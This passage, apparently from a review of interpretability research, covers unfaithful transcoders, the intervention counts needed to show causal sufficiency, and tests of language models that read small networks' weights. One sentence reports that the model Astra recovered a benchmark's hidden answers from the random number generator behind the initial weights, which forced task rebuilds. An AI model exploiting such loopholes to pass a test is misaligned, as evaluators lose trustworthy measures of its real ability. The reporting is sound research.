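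Sign patterns reveal this circuit because the signs of two weights determine a neuron's class. A search for small codes with little overlap would find none, because neurons with two positive weights make up more than half of the layer for every pair.

### Why matching outputs does not establish a mechanism

Researchers usually test a simpler description of a network by checking whether its outputs match the network's. Both readings of Casper's transformer did well on such tests. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (2025), Chris Olah of Anthropic built an example in which the wrong description passes this test for a known reason. The original network computes the absolute value of each input with two ReLUs, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A second network, called a transcoder, is trained to imitate it, with a penalty for having many units active at once.

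On varied data, the transcoder learned almost exactly the original pairs of ReLUs. When Olah made one input, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), recur in 5 per cent of the training data, the transcoder devoted a unit to that input, which the original network does not treat specially. The penalty favours this unit because it handles the repeated input alone, while the faithful solution needs three active units. More repetition and a stronger penalty both made such units more likely.

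The difference appears in how the outputs respond to small input changes. Suppose the special unit computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and adds the result to each of the first three outputs. At (1, 1, 1) it produces the correct values, 1, 1 and 1. If x₁ falls to 0.9, the original network lowers only the first output, but the special unit lowers all three. Penalizing such differences in response removed the special unit in this example, although some other units stayed slightly off. Olah describes the note as very preliminary and asks readers to place low confidence in it.

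In that example, testing the network on the right inputs could still expose the error. When two networks give the same output for every input, only an experiment on their internal values can tell them apart. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks on running parity, which is whether the number of 1s so far is odd, and all 30 reached 100 per cent accuracy.

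To find the units that carry the parity, the researchers then ran a network on one sequence, replaced the values of some hidden units with those from a run on another sequence, and checked whether the output switched to the other sequence's parity. A set of units counted as sufficient if this worked in more than 90 per cent of 512 cases. The smallest sufficient set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The number also varies in larger networks. Ten training runs of the language model Pythia-160m, differing only in random seed, ended with one to five attention heads carrying the answer to the same task.

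Networks that use different numbers of units may still use the same algorithm, because one may store a parity in two units while another spreads the same parity over three. The number also depends on the success rate a set of units must reach to count as sufficient. In one network, where the cut-off was 90 per cent, the best set of three units crossed it between two points in training. The size of the smallest sufficient set therefore fell from four to three, although the network's accuracy stayed at or near 100 per cent.

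He and colleagues also prove how many interventions a claim of this kind requires, a number that rises as the success rate gets closer to the cut-off. If the best small set succeeds 92 per cent of the time and the cut-off is 90 per cent, asserting that the set is sufficient at a 5 per cent error level takes at least about 1,260 interventions on average. If the set succeeds 91 per cent of the time, the minimum is about 5,230, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number needed. Comparing the success rate in a small test directly with the cut-off is unreliable. In their tests on six language models, when a claim was false by half a percentage point, an estimate from 100 prompts still supported it 38 per cent of the time.

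Experiments on inputs and outputs alone cannot always answer such questions. The same paper describes a recurrent network and a feed-forward chain, both built from noisy parity units, whose outputs are identical at the moment of measurement. No number of input-output trials can distinguish them, but with a recording from one interior unit, 17 trials distinguish them with odds of about 20 to 1.

### Language models as readers of weights

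Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026) that a general-purpose language model can read the weights of small networks. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of four game-playing networks as text and asked which game each one played. It identified all four without tools. It identified Breakout from 17,253 weights, with a stated confidence of 99 per cent.

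Working out from a network's weights which game it plays is easier than the number of weights suggests. The prompts labelled the input channels, for example as "agent" or "moving objects", and each first-layer weight belongs to a known cell of the game board. *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) adds up the sizes of these weights for each cell with three lines of code. The resulting picture shows the player's positions in Breakout as a line along the bottom, and it also shows the maze in Pac-Man. *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* (Honnibal, 2026) points out that the model read raw numbers to name the games but wrote Python programs to analyse a transformer with 7.2 million parameters.

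The WEBench benchmark tested the ability more systematically, on 1,461 problems with small networks. Astra could write and run analysis programs, but it could not train anything and could run a network at most 50 times. The results depended on what settled the correct answer:

| What settles the answer | Passed |
|---|---|
| The weights alone | 448 of 448 |
| The weights and statistical assumptions stated in the task | 256 of 271 |
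| The network's behaviour on real data that Astra did not see | 514 of 742 |

In one task of the first kind, a recurrent network contained six disguised counters, and Astra had to find how many steps the outputs take to repeat. The answer could exceed 10¹³, far too many steps to simulate. Astra read each counter's period from the weights and combined the periods by modular arithmetic. For example, three counters with periods of 7, 11 and 13 first return to their starting points together after 7 × 11 × 13 = 1,001 steps. Astra solved all 20 instances without running a network.

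The failures on real data often came from an untested assumption. In one task, Astra had to merge pairs of dog or cat breeds in a classifier by rewriting its last layer. It gave each merged class the average of the two breeds' weights and failed all ten times. Suppose a photograph scores 10 for its own breed, 2 for the partner breed and 7 for an unrelated class. Averaging gives the merged class a score of 6, so the classifier picks the unrelated class. Taking the larger of the two weights for each feature keeps the score at 10 or above, because the features are never negative. This works for eight of the ten networks. Astra found this method itself after the researchers told it about the features.

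On problems that depend on unseen data, Astra failed 41 per cent of the time when it did not run the network and 20 per cent of the time when it did. The problems in the two groups were different, so the gap does not prove that running the network helps. The totals leave out 149 misses for which nobody had demonstrated a solution within the rules. The researchers also had to rebuild some early tasks after Astra recovered hidden answers from the random number generator that had produced the initial weights. On 30 of the problems that Astra found hardest, it solved 13 and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved 29.

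Tests without tools show more clearly what a language model can learn from the numbers alone. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters. Claude's local arithmetic was accurate. For example, it correctly inferred from the running averages stored in a barely trained network that training had lasted about three steps. When asked what the networks had learned, it tended to name a familiar dataset. It identified CIFAR-10 networks correctly, but it also answered CIFAR-10 for all three networks trained on photographs of fast food. It described a satellite-image classifier with 99.6 per cent accuracy as a classifier of animals. After Ahmed scrambled the weights, which left the classifier no better than chance, Claude's best guess was still CIFAR-10, with 45 per cent confidence. Most conditions had only one run, and Ahmed does not treat the results as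 a refutation of Takehi and colleagues, who used another model and other networks.

Replications found the same mixture of correct and incorrect answers. In Kundu's *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained and named the right Atari game in 14 of 20 attempts. When asked which language each of three small text models had learned, it answered "English" all 15 times, although one had learned Python code and another Japanese in Latin script.

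*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, Alan Turing Institute, 2026) repeated the game experiment three times with each of two models, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Both models gave 12 correct answers out of 12, and their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights. On three new games that the researchers designed, Astra recovered where things are on the board but mostly missed how the game works.

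Networks that a language model wrote are much easier to read than trained ones. Astra wrote a Breakout network in which only 815 of 20,486 weights are non-zero. Many of these weights have values in the hundreds, so the units behave almost like step functions. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Claude, separately, to translate this network into a Python program without running it. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. If the states were independent random draws, this would put the rate of disagreement below about 6 in 100,000. Networks trained in the ordinary way in the same experiments use nearly all their weights, with a typical size of 0.08, so success on a written network is little evidence that they could be translated as accurately.

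A language model's answer requires less trust if it comes with something others can check. In one WEBench task, the language model is given two ReLU networks, each with 16 inputs between −1 and 1, and must determine whether they agree for all input values in that range. To pass, it must supply either a set of input values on which the networks disagree or a certificate of agreement that a separate program can verify. Astra passed all 15 of the benchmark's verification problems whose answers depend only on the weights.
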